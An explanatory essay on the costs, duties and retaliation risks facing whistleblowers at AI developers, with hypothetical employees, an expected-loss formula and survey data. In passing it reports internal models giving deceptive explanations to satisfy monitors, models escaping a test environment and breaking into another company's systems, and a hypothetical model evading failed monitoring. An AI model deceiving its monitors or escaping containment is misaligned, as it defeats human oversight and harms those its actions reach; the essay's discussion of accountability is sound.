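# Financial and Legal Costs of Whistleblowing for Employees of AI Developers

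## What whistleblowing at an AI developer involves and what it can cost

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who believes something there is wrong or dangerous and reports it to someone who may be able to act on it. At a company that builds advanced AI models, this is typically a researcher or engineer who has seen a worrying test result or a system that misbehaves, and who tells senior management, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Whistleblowers can lose their jobs, company shares worth several years' salary and, for some foreign staff, the right to stay in the country. Laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom forbid some kinds of retaliation by employers, but they leave gaps, and an employee who wins in court may wait years for the money.

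Most research on whistleblowing uses a definition from Near and Miceli's 1985 paper, *Organizational Dissidence*. Under this definition, a current or former member of an organization blows the whistle by disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to a person or body that may be able to bring about action. The whistleblower lacks the authority to end the practice alone, so a head of safety who uses their authority to cancel a risky launch is not blowing the whistle. The definition also excludes an employee who merely dislikes a decision the company was entitled to make and suggests a better one. It fits disputes at AI developers slightly less well, because they often concern a danger that nobody intends rather than a practice that somebody chose. The wording at the top therefore includes both "conduct or danger".

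An internal report goes to a senior manager, the legal department or the board. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislator, an outside group, a journalist or the public. Some scholars count only external reports as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included both, arguing that any report may threaten the organisation by showing that somebody knows about the practice and intends to stop it. Their definition seems right for estimating costs, because an employer can punish either kind of report. The same person also often makes both. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from many industries and found that half made their first report externally and more than 80% made their last report externally.

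Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because of a report, such as dismissal, demotion, withheld pay or a lawsuit. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing the employer's reason. Employment in the United States is usually at will, which means that an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid and generally need not give one. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them wrote that he had received no written reason, while the company referred to a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). An employee who wants compensation has to show that the employer acted because of the report and that the report was a protected disclosure, meaning that it met a particular law's conditions on content, recipient and belief. Most of these laws require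 a reasonable belief, so a report that proves wrong can still be protected if a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed it.

### Why insiders matter at these companies

Outsiders cannot see much of what might go wrong at an AI developer. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by the company's own staff provides none of this information. Regulators cannot independently find out that it exists or what it can do. Such models also tend to run with fewer restraints than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training other models. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug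 companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing on people.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that companies already use some models internally for a long time before releasing them, and may have strong reasons never to release their most advanced ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. But Kwon and Casper note that these summaries leave out the underlying test data and that no independent party verifies them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had found the same shortage of information about safety practices and pre-release testing, and listed whistleblower protection and outside evaluation among the remedies.

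News reports from late 2026 show why outsiders struggle to judge safety concerns at AI developers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on a widening gap between the power of AI systems and human control over them. Some of the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people who monitor them, according to a summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) observed that the reporting contained no comparable measurements, so outsiders can hardly judge how much weight the fears deserve.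 Anonymous warnings and company assurances do not settle the matter, but an insider might help settle it by giving test records to a body able to check them. The records need checking because insiders can be wrong too, and a researcher on one team may not know what safeguards another team has built.

Employees may also lack legal protection, because many of the dangers they fear are legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little manipulation, the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the release breaks no law or regulation, an employee who alerts the government is not protected by California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of violations. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap, but only for catastrophic risks. *Congress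 Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses a real event from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

### The kinds of cost

The largest sum at stake for employees of AI developers is usually their equity, the shares or rights to shares that form a large part of their pay. Equity vests gradually, which means employees earn it by staying at the company. Because companies often grant more shares over time, even a long-serving employee may have a lot of unvested equity. Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer, a sale in which the company sets the terms, including who may take part.

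Some losses follow more or less automatically once a dismissal happens. Others happen only if the employer, or somebody else, takes a further step.

| Kind of cost | Follows from a dismissal | Remains a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Job | The salary stops | The employer gives a bad reference |
| Equity | Unvested shares normally lapse | The company cancels vested shares or bars their sale |
| Cash | Housing and living costs continue without pay | Savings run out before the next job begins |
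| Immigration status | A work visa loses its basis | No new sponsor appears in time, and the employee has to leave |
| Lawsuits | The employee pays for legal advice | The company sues over confidential information |
| Career | The employee's work breaks off | Other developers decline to hire |
| Health | Strain, and in the United States often the end of the employer's health insurance | Lasting illness |

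The costs in the middle column are certain only if the employee is dismissed, except for legal advice, which a careful employee pays for before reporting anything. The costs in the right-hand column may never arise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

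Threatened costs matter even though they seldom arrive. Most staff have signed a confidentiality agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share company information, and some have encountered a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it is based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against whistleblowers, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot know how a court will rule three years later. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding of the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress, that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that they are. A company can make such a threat at almost no cost. For the employee, a lawsuit of unknown size that will probably never come is much harder to plan for than six months without salary.

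### Two invented employees

Two hypothetical employees help put numbers on these costs. Both work at a private AI developer, so they cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. Not all AI developers are private. Anthropic's shares were already trading publicly in November 2026, when IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentioned that they had fallen below their IPO price.

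Employee A is a US citizen who has worked at the company for four years and has a salary of $350,000. The employee has $2 million in vested equity, $3 million in unvested equity, $150,000 in cash and a $1.2 million mortgage.

Employee B has worked there for 18 months and holds an H-1B, a temporary US work visa, so B's permission to stay depends on an employer's sponsorship. B has $400,000 vested, $1.6 million unvested and $60,000 in savings.

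Both believe that the company is using a new model internally even though people there know that the monitoring meant to catch the model misbehaving fails. Neither has the authority to stop this, so reporting it would be whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense. It is not obvious whether the practice breaks any law.

If dismissed, A would lose $3 million of unvested shares and B would lose $1.6 million. But A would keep 40% of their total holding, compared with 20% for B, and could look for work without an immigration deadline.

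### A formula for the expected loss

The money side of the decision fits into one line:

*Expected loss = chance of being identified × chance of retaliation if identified × (equity + wages + legal and moving costs lost) − expected recovery*

The chance of being identified is 100% for anyone who signs a report. Reporting anonymously lowers it, though perhaps not by much if only five people have seen the test results. The chance of retaliation is the chance that the company retaliates once it knows the employee's name. The amount in brackets is what the employee would lose if dismissed, and it would be smaller for a demotion. Expected recovery is the amount a settlement or court award might bring, multiplied by the chance of getting it, which takes into account the chance that retaliation happens at all.

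The figures in this calculation of Employee A's expected loss are placeholders chosen only to show the method. Suppose A has an 80% chance of being identified and, if identified, a 50% chance of being dismissed. On dismissal, A would lose the $3 million of unvested shares, six months' salary ($175,000) and $75,000 in legal and moving costs. A 10% chance that the company also cancels the $2 million of vested shares adds $200,000, bringing the total to $3.45 million. Multiplying this by 0.8 and by 0.5 gives $1.38 million. If A, once dismissed, has a 25% chance of recovering $1 million, the expected recovery is 0.4 × 0.25 × $1 million, or $100,000. The expected loss is then $1.28 million.

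How the expected loss changes with each assumption matters more than the total. Because the formula multiplies the two chances, halving either one halves the loss. A way of reporting that cut the chance of identification to 40% would reduce the loss to $640,000, while another six months without work would add only $70,000. Unvested equity makes up 87% of the bracket, so the estimate depends heavily on how A values shares that A has not yet earned. Counting them in full is probably too pessimistic, because A would have had to work for them, might have left anyway, and may get new shares from the next employer. If a new job replaced half of them, the expected loss would fall to $680,000. Shares in a private company may also be worth much more or much less than its latest valuation suggests.

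The loss formula covers only the results an employee fears, so its most obvious omission is any reason to report. Near and Miceli drew on expectancy theory, in which people weigh each possible result of an act by how likely it seems and how much they want or fear it. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents ranked the prospect that a report would work among the two most important motivating factors, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. They tentatively took this to mean that people first ask whether a report would change anything and consider the punishment only if it would. Federal staff are harder to dismiss than at-will employees, so fear may well matter more at a private company.

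The calculation also leaves out moral reasons. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of their 30 whistleblowers acted at least partly from moral motives, while money played a part for 27%. Their sample consists of famous people who did report, so it tells us little about colleagues who stayed silent, but it suggests that people who report are seldom those for whom the calculation favors reporting. Fear discourages reporting, and it may be out of proportion to the odds of retaliation. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation held people back in more than 40% of the cases.

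An average also obscures the risk of ruin. If a report carried a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million, that would add $100,000 to the expected loss, which is small next to Employee A's unvested shares. But Employee B would either pay nothing or face a bill more than thirty times B's savings, and might reasonably refuse that gamble even if the expected loss looked tolerable. Some severe harms have no price at all, such as the death threats that four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers received. The formula also fits B's visa badly, because if B had to leave the country, the calculation would include only the cost of flights and a removal van.

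## When an employee ought to report despite the cost

Employee A can use the formula to estimate what a report might cost, but not to decide whether the report is worth that cost or whether A owes it to anyone. Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions in relation to engineers who know of unsafe products or civil servants who know state secrets. Most accept that it is sometimes permissible for an employee to make a serious danger public, but they disagree much more about when it is wrong to stay silent.

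### Where the duty might come from

Richard De George, a business ethicist, proposed what The Ethics Centre calls the standard framework. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes his original wording, which permits engineers to go public about a product if it will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every channel inside the company, including the board. Going public becomes a duty only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. An employee who has tried everything internally but doubts that anyone outside would act is therefore permitted to go public but has no duty to do so.

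Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that this theory does not fit what we know about whistleblowers. Reporting costs them a great deal, some of them expose wrongs that cause no obvious harm, and many prevent nothing. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and who testified to a presidential commission after the disaster. His testimony could not save the crew. (It might have helped to prevent another accident, and defenders of the standard theory say that Davis misread such cases.)

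Davis based the duty on complicity instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, he holds that employees must reveal what they know when they believe that the firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to it if they stay silent.

Suppose Employee A helped build the monitoring that fails, while Employee B prepares data for a different model. The company can treat the new model as supervised partly because of A's work, so A is complicit. B contributes almost nothing, and so may have no duty to report under Davis's account, even though B knows exactly what A knows. That is an odd result if the point of reporting is to protect people, since B's information would protect them just as well.

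In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola contrast an "extrema ratio" view, in which whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience, with a "deontic" view, in which it is an ordinary duty that lets an organisation correct itself. In their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* they conclude that reporting is a duty when it is part of an organisation's own practice of accountability, while individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. On this view, A would have to report the failed test for much the same reason that an accountant has to report a discrepancy in the accounts, and the company would have to provide a channel for reporting it.

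Their theory is mainly about public institutions, and an engineer at a private company holds no public office. Extending it to a company whose mistakes could hurt the public seems reasonable, but this is an analogy. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* raises a different problem with a related account of corruption: people low in a hierarchy have less power to resist bad practices, so not everyone in it bears the same responsibility. The paper also treats whistleblowing as a last resort.

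Sissela Bok's *Secrets* focuses on how whistleblowers affect other people. They dissent from their colleagues, break loyalty with them and usually accuse somebody, so they need to get the facts right, try less damaging routes and treat the accused fairly. *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) cites Bok for the argument that disclosure can also break a promise of secrecy. Many philosophers conclude that whistleblowing is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is always something wrong with it that better reasons must outweigh. *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing* (Eslami, 2023) replies that whistleblowing could equally be called pro tanto right, and that both labels are mistaken. "Pro tanto wrong" fits some reports badly. For example, an employee who tells the board that the monitoring fails breaks no promise to the company.

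### How much proof, and whom to tell first

De George's requirement that the employee have documents is a problem for A, who can read the test results at work but may have no right to take copies home. If the duty to report depends on having documents, a company could free its staff from it by locking up its records. A better rule would let A describe the results precisely and say where an inspector could find them.

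Davis's account requires A to have good grounds for the belief, but not evidence that would persuade a stranger. Ceva and Bocchiola's account requires even less, because an internal report is a request for somebody to check, and one worrying test is enough to justify that. A would need more evidence before telling a newspaper that a named executive knowingly put the public at risk, and here Bok's concern for the accused seems right. The larger the audience and the more serious the accusation, the more proof A should need.

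There are good reasons to try internal channels first. Managers can switch the model off the same day, and they may know about a safeguard that A has never seen. Under the later version of De George's conditions given by The Ethics Centre, whistleblowing without first telling a supervisor is "not clearly justifiable". But an internal report also warns the people who might punish A or tamper with the evidence. In this case, people at the company already know that the monitoring fails. Telling the same managers again would do little except add to the written record, though the board may not know about the failure.

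Formal channels outside the company can also fail to help. In *Whistleblowing*, Martin recalls that whistleblowers regularly phoned him when he was president of Whistleblowers Australia. Typically, they had suffered reprisals, gone to an official body such as an ombudsman, and received no useful help. His experience doesn't show how often official channels fail, because people whose complaints succeeded had less reason to phone him, but it is a reason not to assume that a channel works just because it exists.

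An employee should probably have to try only the internal channels that have a realistic chance of fixing the problem in time. Boot's proposal for state secrets would give whistleblowers a full legal defence if the disclosure serves the public interest, comes as a last resort and does as little harm as possible. Under his proposal, someone who serves the public interest but skips an available channel would probably get a lighter sentence instead of a full defence. Morally, too, bypassing the board can be a fault without making the whole report wrong.

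### A small chance of a very large harm

De George wrote of harm that a product "will" do. That word fits a car with a dangerous fuel tank, because with enough cars on the road some will burn. It is harder to apply to a single AI model that will probably do nothing terrible even if nobody monitors it properly.

Suppose the unmonitored model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10. If A's report has a 20% chance of getting the problem fixed in time, it saves two lives on average, at an expected cost to A of $1.28 million. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the low probability of an accident doesn't seem enough to free A from any obligation, just as it wouldn't be enough for an employee at a nuclear plant.

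Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size can also justify far too many reports. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths. Almost anyone at an AI developer can imagine a scenario with those odds, and nobody can tell them apart from one in a trillion. The estimate therefore has to rest on something the employee has observed and a believable path from there to the harm. A test in which the monitoring missed real misbehaviour would qualify, but a general fear of advanced AI would not. Some United States laws draw a similar line by protecting warnings of a "substantial and specific danger".

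Davis's account requires less calculation. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road, and a company that knowingly runs a badly monitored model may be wronging the public even if no accident follows. But every company imposes some risk, so someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

### How much sacrifice a duty can require

According to the demandingness objection, morality can't require people to give up this much, even if A's evidence is good and a report might work. On this view, reporting would be admirable but optional. Most people think a passer-by must ruin a pair of shoes to save a drowning child, but few would say the same about giving up a house.

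However, danger to oneself does not excuse everything. In May 2006 a climber, David Sharp, lay dying a few hundred metres below the summit of Everest while more than forty others went past on their way up. None tried to rescue him. A rescue would have been extremely risky, but it seems wrong that they put the summit first. One explanation is that they were already accepting great danger to climb the mountain, so they could hardly claim that facing any danger at all was too much to ask.

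Complicity weakens the excuse further. People may often refuse to make a huge sacrifice to help a stranger, but they are much less free to refuse when they are causing the harm themselves. A factory owner may not keep poisoning a river just because stopping would cost $1 million. If the company relies on A's monitoring code to justify using the model, A is somewhat like the factory owner. The comparison is imperfect because A could stop contributing by resigning, without reporting anything.

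What A would lose also matters. Most of the money at stake is payment for future work, possibly on the same unsafe system. Losing it hurts less than losing a home, and A would probably keep the vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked OpenAI equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. His choice proves that somebody can accept such a loss, but not that everyone must.

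High pay seems to strengthen an engineer's duty to report, mainly because a rich employee can lose more before suffering real hardship. It is less clear that the salary itself creates a duty, since the salary is for engineering work. Having built the system is a better reason to report, because the engineer contributed to the danger, understands it better than most colleagues and can explain it to someone who might fix it.

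Dependants complicate this because A has moral obligations to them too. If A's children would lose their health care because of a report, that is a serious reason for caution. The reason is weaker if they would have to live in a slightly smaller house, especially as the people whom the model endangers also have children.

B has a better excuse than A for not reporting, because B could lose a visa and has far smaller savings. But this excuses B only from the acts that carry a high risk. B can still write down what happened, raise it in a meeting or ask A to report it. When several people know about a danger, the one who would lose the least by reporting it should arguably go first. But if five people have seen the test results, each may wait for someone richer to report them.

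On balance, A ought to take the results to the board and then, if the board does nothing, to an outside body that can check them. B ought to make sure somebody senior knows, but it would be excusable to go no further. This is a moral judgement, not a case for punishing silence. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) argue in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle* that a moral duty to prevent harm by reporting may be defensible, but that making it law is not feasible.

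### The "Right to Warn" letter

Another response to the demandingness objection is to reduce the costs of reporting to employees. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees asked AI companies to do this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Five still worked there, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

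The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the dangers of their systems than outsiders do, have only weak obligations to tell governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise these companies effectively, employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be causing the problem. They asked companies to promise four things:

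- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

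In the last request, the signatories wanted employees to stay free to go public where no adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

The signatories also claimed that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Lawyers disagreed about how far this was true. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, said that about 45 states have a public policy exception that should protect an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody had broken a law. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, thought that federal law would offer little protection unless the employee could present the concern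 as something a statute covers, such as fraud against investors. If Kohn was right, the signatories overstated the gap in the law, but an employee who relied on his view in 2024 would still have risked their career if a court disagreed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline, which AIWI dates to April 2024, two months before the letter. The hotline partly meets the signatories' request for an anonymous process, but they wanted anonymity that staff could verify and a route to independent experts.

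### The case against a right to warn

Loyalty is the most familiar objection to reporting. Colleagues need to be able to discuss half-finished ideas and embarrassing results without expecting to read about them in a newspaper. If they can't, they may stop writing the results down, which would be bad for safety. This is a strong reason against careless leaks, but a much weaker one against a report to the board or to a regulator that keeps the details private. Loyalty to colleagues also can't plausibly require A to help hide a danger from the people exposed to it.

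Trade secrets raise a harder problem, because companies have legitimate secrets and employees freely promised to keep them. The signatories wanted to protect trade secrets, but they also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information when other processes fail. These aims will sometimes conflict, because a description of why the monitoring fails might also reveal how the model works. The signatories did not specify in the letter who decides how much of that description the public needs.

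A leak could also create a danger. If A published the exact method by which the model evades monitoring, other people might use it. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the signatories without charge, compared a right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. The comparison works well for a confidential warning to someone who can investigate, since checking a false alarm then takes a few days, but less well for publication, which nobody can reverse.

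Critics of government leaks also argue that a lone official has no right to overrule elected representatives about what should stay secret. As Boot explains, they think doing so gives the leaker a larger say than other citizens have. This argument is much weaker at a private company, because voters did not choose its managers to decide what the public may know about a danger.

Employees may also lack relevant information. A knows that one monitoring system fails, but another team may have cut the model off from the internet or limited it to harmless tasks without A knowing. This seems the best objection to going straight to the press, but it is a poor objection to reporting in general, because A can avoid most of the problem by telling someone with access to the missing information. If the company refuses to let any such person investigate, it can't reasonably complain that A didn't have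 all the facts.

### Resigning or staying to argue

Some employees would rather leave than report. A quiet resignation avoids a public fight and lets A find another job first, but A would be certain to lose the $3 million of unvested equity. On the placeholder figures, the expected loss from reporting is $1.28 million. Even if a new employer replaced half of the shares, resigning would still cost more than twice as much as reporting. Resigning would also remove the basis for B's visa, just as a dismissal would.

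Resigning quietly also leaves the monitoring broken. It may satisfy an employee who only wants to stop contributing, although A's old code would keep running. The company also loses someone who knew about the problem and cared about it.

An employee who resigns publicly at least alerts outsiders that something may be wrong. William Saunders, for example, left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to the US Senate that September. But people who leave usually remain bound by confidentiality, as Kokotajlo did, so they often can't give the details others would need to check their warning. They also can no longer see whether the company fixes the problem. Davis's definition of whistleblowing seems too narrow because it excludes disclosures by people who have left. A former employee can have the same evidence as a current one and may have more freedom to use it.

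An employee usually loses least by staying to argue, and this sometimes works. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in late 2026 that staff should object loudly inside AI companies and sometimes quit and speak publicly. He thinks companies listen partly because they fear losing the talented people they need. If so, an employee has less influence when the company can tell they would never leave.

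Staying is risky because A has a large financial reason to believe that the argument is going well. If the unvested equity vests evenly over three years, A earns about $83,000 in shares for each month at the company. A would do better to decide in advance what would count as failure. For instance, A might give the managers two weeks to repair the monitoring or stop using the model, go to the board if they do neither, and set a date for going outside the company if the board does not act.

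## How often people who report wrongdoing are punished

The estimate of Employee A's expected loss used a placeholder of 50% for the chance of dismissal once the company knows who made the report. Published rates of punishment in other industries range from 8% to 84%, mostly because researchers asked different groups of people and defined retaliation differently.

### People known to have blown the whistle

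Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from Wikipedia's list of notable whistleblowers and a similar list from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation (17 certainly did, and the evidence on three more was unclear). Some 27–37% were harassed, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

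Fewer than a third of the whistleblowers unjustly lost their jobs, which seems low for a list of famous cases. One likely reason is that 43% of the organisations were government bodies, whose staff are harder to dismiss.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US firms between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who had first brought it to light. In 27 cases it was an employee, and ten of these employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, pressed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. With so few people, a single different answer would change the rate by six percentage points.

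The 27 also do not include any employee who secretly tipped off a reporter and escaped notice. Dyck and colleagues credited the press with exposing a fraud when a newspaper broke the story without naming a source, but they acknowledged that an employee might have been the source.

The highest rates of punishment come from research that the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published in 1999, on 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that 69% of those who reported internally and 84% of those who reported externally were fired or forced to resign or retire. But she found her sample through a support service for whistleblowers, which gave her the phone numbers of nearly 1,000 people who had called it after its number appeared in a magazine. People whose managers had thanked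 them and fixed the problem had little reason to call, so the sample probably overrepresents whistleblowers who were punished.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a much larger sample, though all of it comes from one kind of lawsuit. The False Claims Act, a US law, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of any money recovered. The paper draws on court records of suits filed between 1994 and 2012, with information on up to 1,168 whistleblowers. Employees alleged that they were fired in more than a third of cases, harassed in about 16%, threatened in about 10% and demoted in about 6%. They alleged no retaliation in only 21% of cases. These claims come from the employees themselves, and an employee suing a company has good reason to mention every mistreatment.

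### Surveys of ordinary employees

Retaliation rates are mostly lower in surveys of the general workforce. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) summarises a 2011 survey in which 45% of US workers had observed wrongdoing. Of those, 65% had reported it, and 22% of the people who reported it said they had experienced retaliation.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. Jaclyn Jaeger's summary of the 2023 survey gives a worldwide figure of 46%, the same as in 2020. Employers may have become harsher, but the Initiative also moved from a US survey to a global one over these years, and a change in the questions could explain part of the rise.

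Other researchers have found much less retaliation. According to *Whistle blowers face retaliation*, the researcher Marcia Miceli said that about 8% of respondents in one of her studies had experienced it. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees said that they had faced retaliation after making a report or had seen it happen to somebody else, as did 40% of board members.

The largest recent survey mainly shows how often employees do not report misconduct. Ethisphere (2025), a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, analysed more than 1.2 million responses from employees at 98 companies in 58 countries. Half of the employees who witnessed misconduct did not report it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025). Companies that let an outside firm survey their staff about ethics are probably better than average,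 so the share who do not report may be higher elsewhere.

### Why the rates differ

Studies of publicly known cases overstate how often whistleblowers are punished, because journalists are more likely to write about an engineer who lost a career than about one whose manager quickly fixed the problem. Samples drawn from support lines and lawsuits also overrepresent people who were punished. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, warned that scholars from different fields were perpetuating myths about whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation.

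Surveys can count very minor harms as retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021) says it measures retaliation "perceived by employees" after a report, so someone whose colleagues stop inviting them to lunch can truthfully answer yes, as can someone who loses a job. Employees may also blame the report for a poor appraisal they would have received anyway. These harms can be real, but a 46% chance of feeling punished does not imply a 46% chance of losing $3 million in unvested equity.

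Surveys can also understate the risk of retaliation for someone like A. They include anonymous reporters whom the employer never identified, whereas the formula uses the chance of retaliation once the company knows the reporter's name. They may also miss employees who lost their jobs over a report and are out of work when the next survey is taken.

These rates all leave out people who stayed silent. The 2011 survey allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Out of 1,000 workers, 450 saw wrongdoing, about 292 reported it, and about 64 of those said they suffered retaliation. Of the 158 who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. That is about 72 people, slightly more than the number who said they suffered it. If all 72 had reported and half of them had suffered retaliation, the overall rate would have risen from 22% to about 28%. This increase is noticeable but far too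 small to close the gap between the surveys and the studies of famous cases.

### What makes retaliation more likely

In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. They concluded that the best predictors of retaliation may be features of the workplace and the situation, such as how the organisation treats dissent. Personal qualities seem to be less useful predictors. This should worry A, who might assume that four years of good work offer some protection. Rothschild said that whistleblowing tends to be more common among high performers, and most of the people in her sample lost their jobs anyway.

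In Miceli's study, retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, when the wrongdoing harmed the general public, and when nobody resolved the employee's complaint. The case of the unmonitored model comes close to this description. If the company stopped using the model, its research would slow down. The danger is to the public, though nobody has been harmed yet. People at the company already know that the monitoring fails, which makes a quick resolution less likely.

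Miceli also suggested that managers may punish anonymous whistleblowers more harshly because they see not coming forward as disloyal. Reporting anonymously may therefore protect an employee less than expected. Suppose anonymity halves an employee's chance of being identified, from 80% to 40%, but raises the chance of being dismissed if identified from 50% to 75%. The overall chance of dismissal then falls from 40% to 30%, rather than to 20%.

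### Saying one would report, and doing it

A and B may also misjudge their own behaviour. In Gallup surveys, about nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour, but only 40% of those who knew of such behaviour had reported it (Wetherell and Pendell, *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*).

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found a related problem in the research. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did. Much of the literature relies on hypothetical questions, partly because actual whistleblowers are hard to find. (One pair of researchers needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.)

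*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compares real and imagined decisions to report wrongdoing, using a survey of 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime at work, and Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it and what they had feared. He asked everyone else to imagine the same situation. Among those who had faced a real decision, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with a chance of reporting about eight percentage points lower. Among those who imagined the decision, the difference was a quarter as large.

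That result is tentative because only 215 of the real decisions entered the analysis, and the difference became statistically insignificant when Oelrich compared only people with firm intentions. His measure of fear also included doubts about whether anyone would investigate properly and keep the employee's name confidential. Still, it makes sense that fear grows once the threat is real, which is another reason for A to set deadlines in advance.

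Some employees also stay silent because they doubt that a report would lead to action. In a Gallup survey of employees who had not reported unethical behaviour, 20% said they were afraid of retaliation, and 22% thought nobody would act on the report. This fits the older finding that federal employees cared more about whether a report would work than about protection from punishment.

### Why reports usually start inside and move outward

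Most people who report a problem at work begin with someone they know. Half of the people who reported a problem in Gallup's survey had told their manager. This is the easiest route, and it usually reflects trust. A self-described whistleblower wrote for LLRX, a legal research site, that whistleblowers often believe in their organisation and its procedures and don't expect a hostile response. Many don't yet think of themselves as whistleblowers, because they are just reporting a fault to the person whose job is to fix it.

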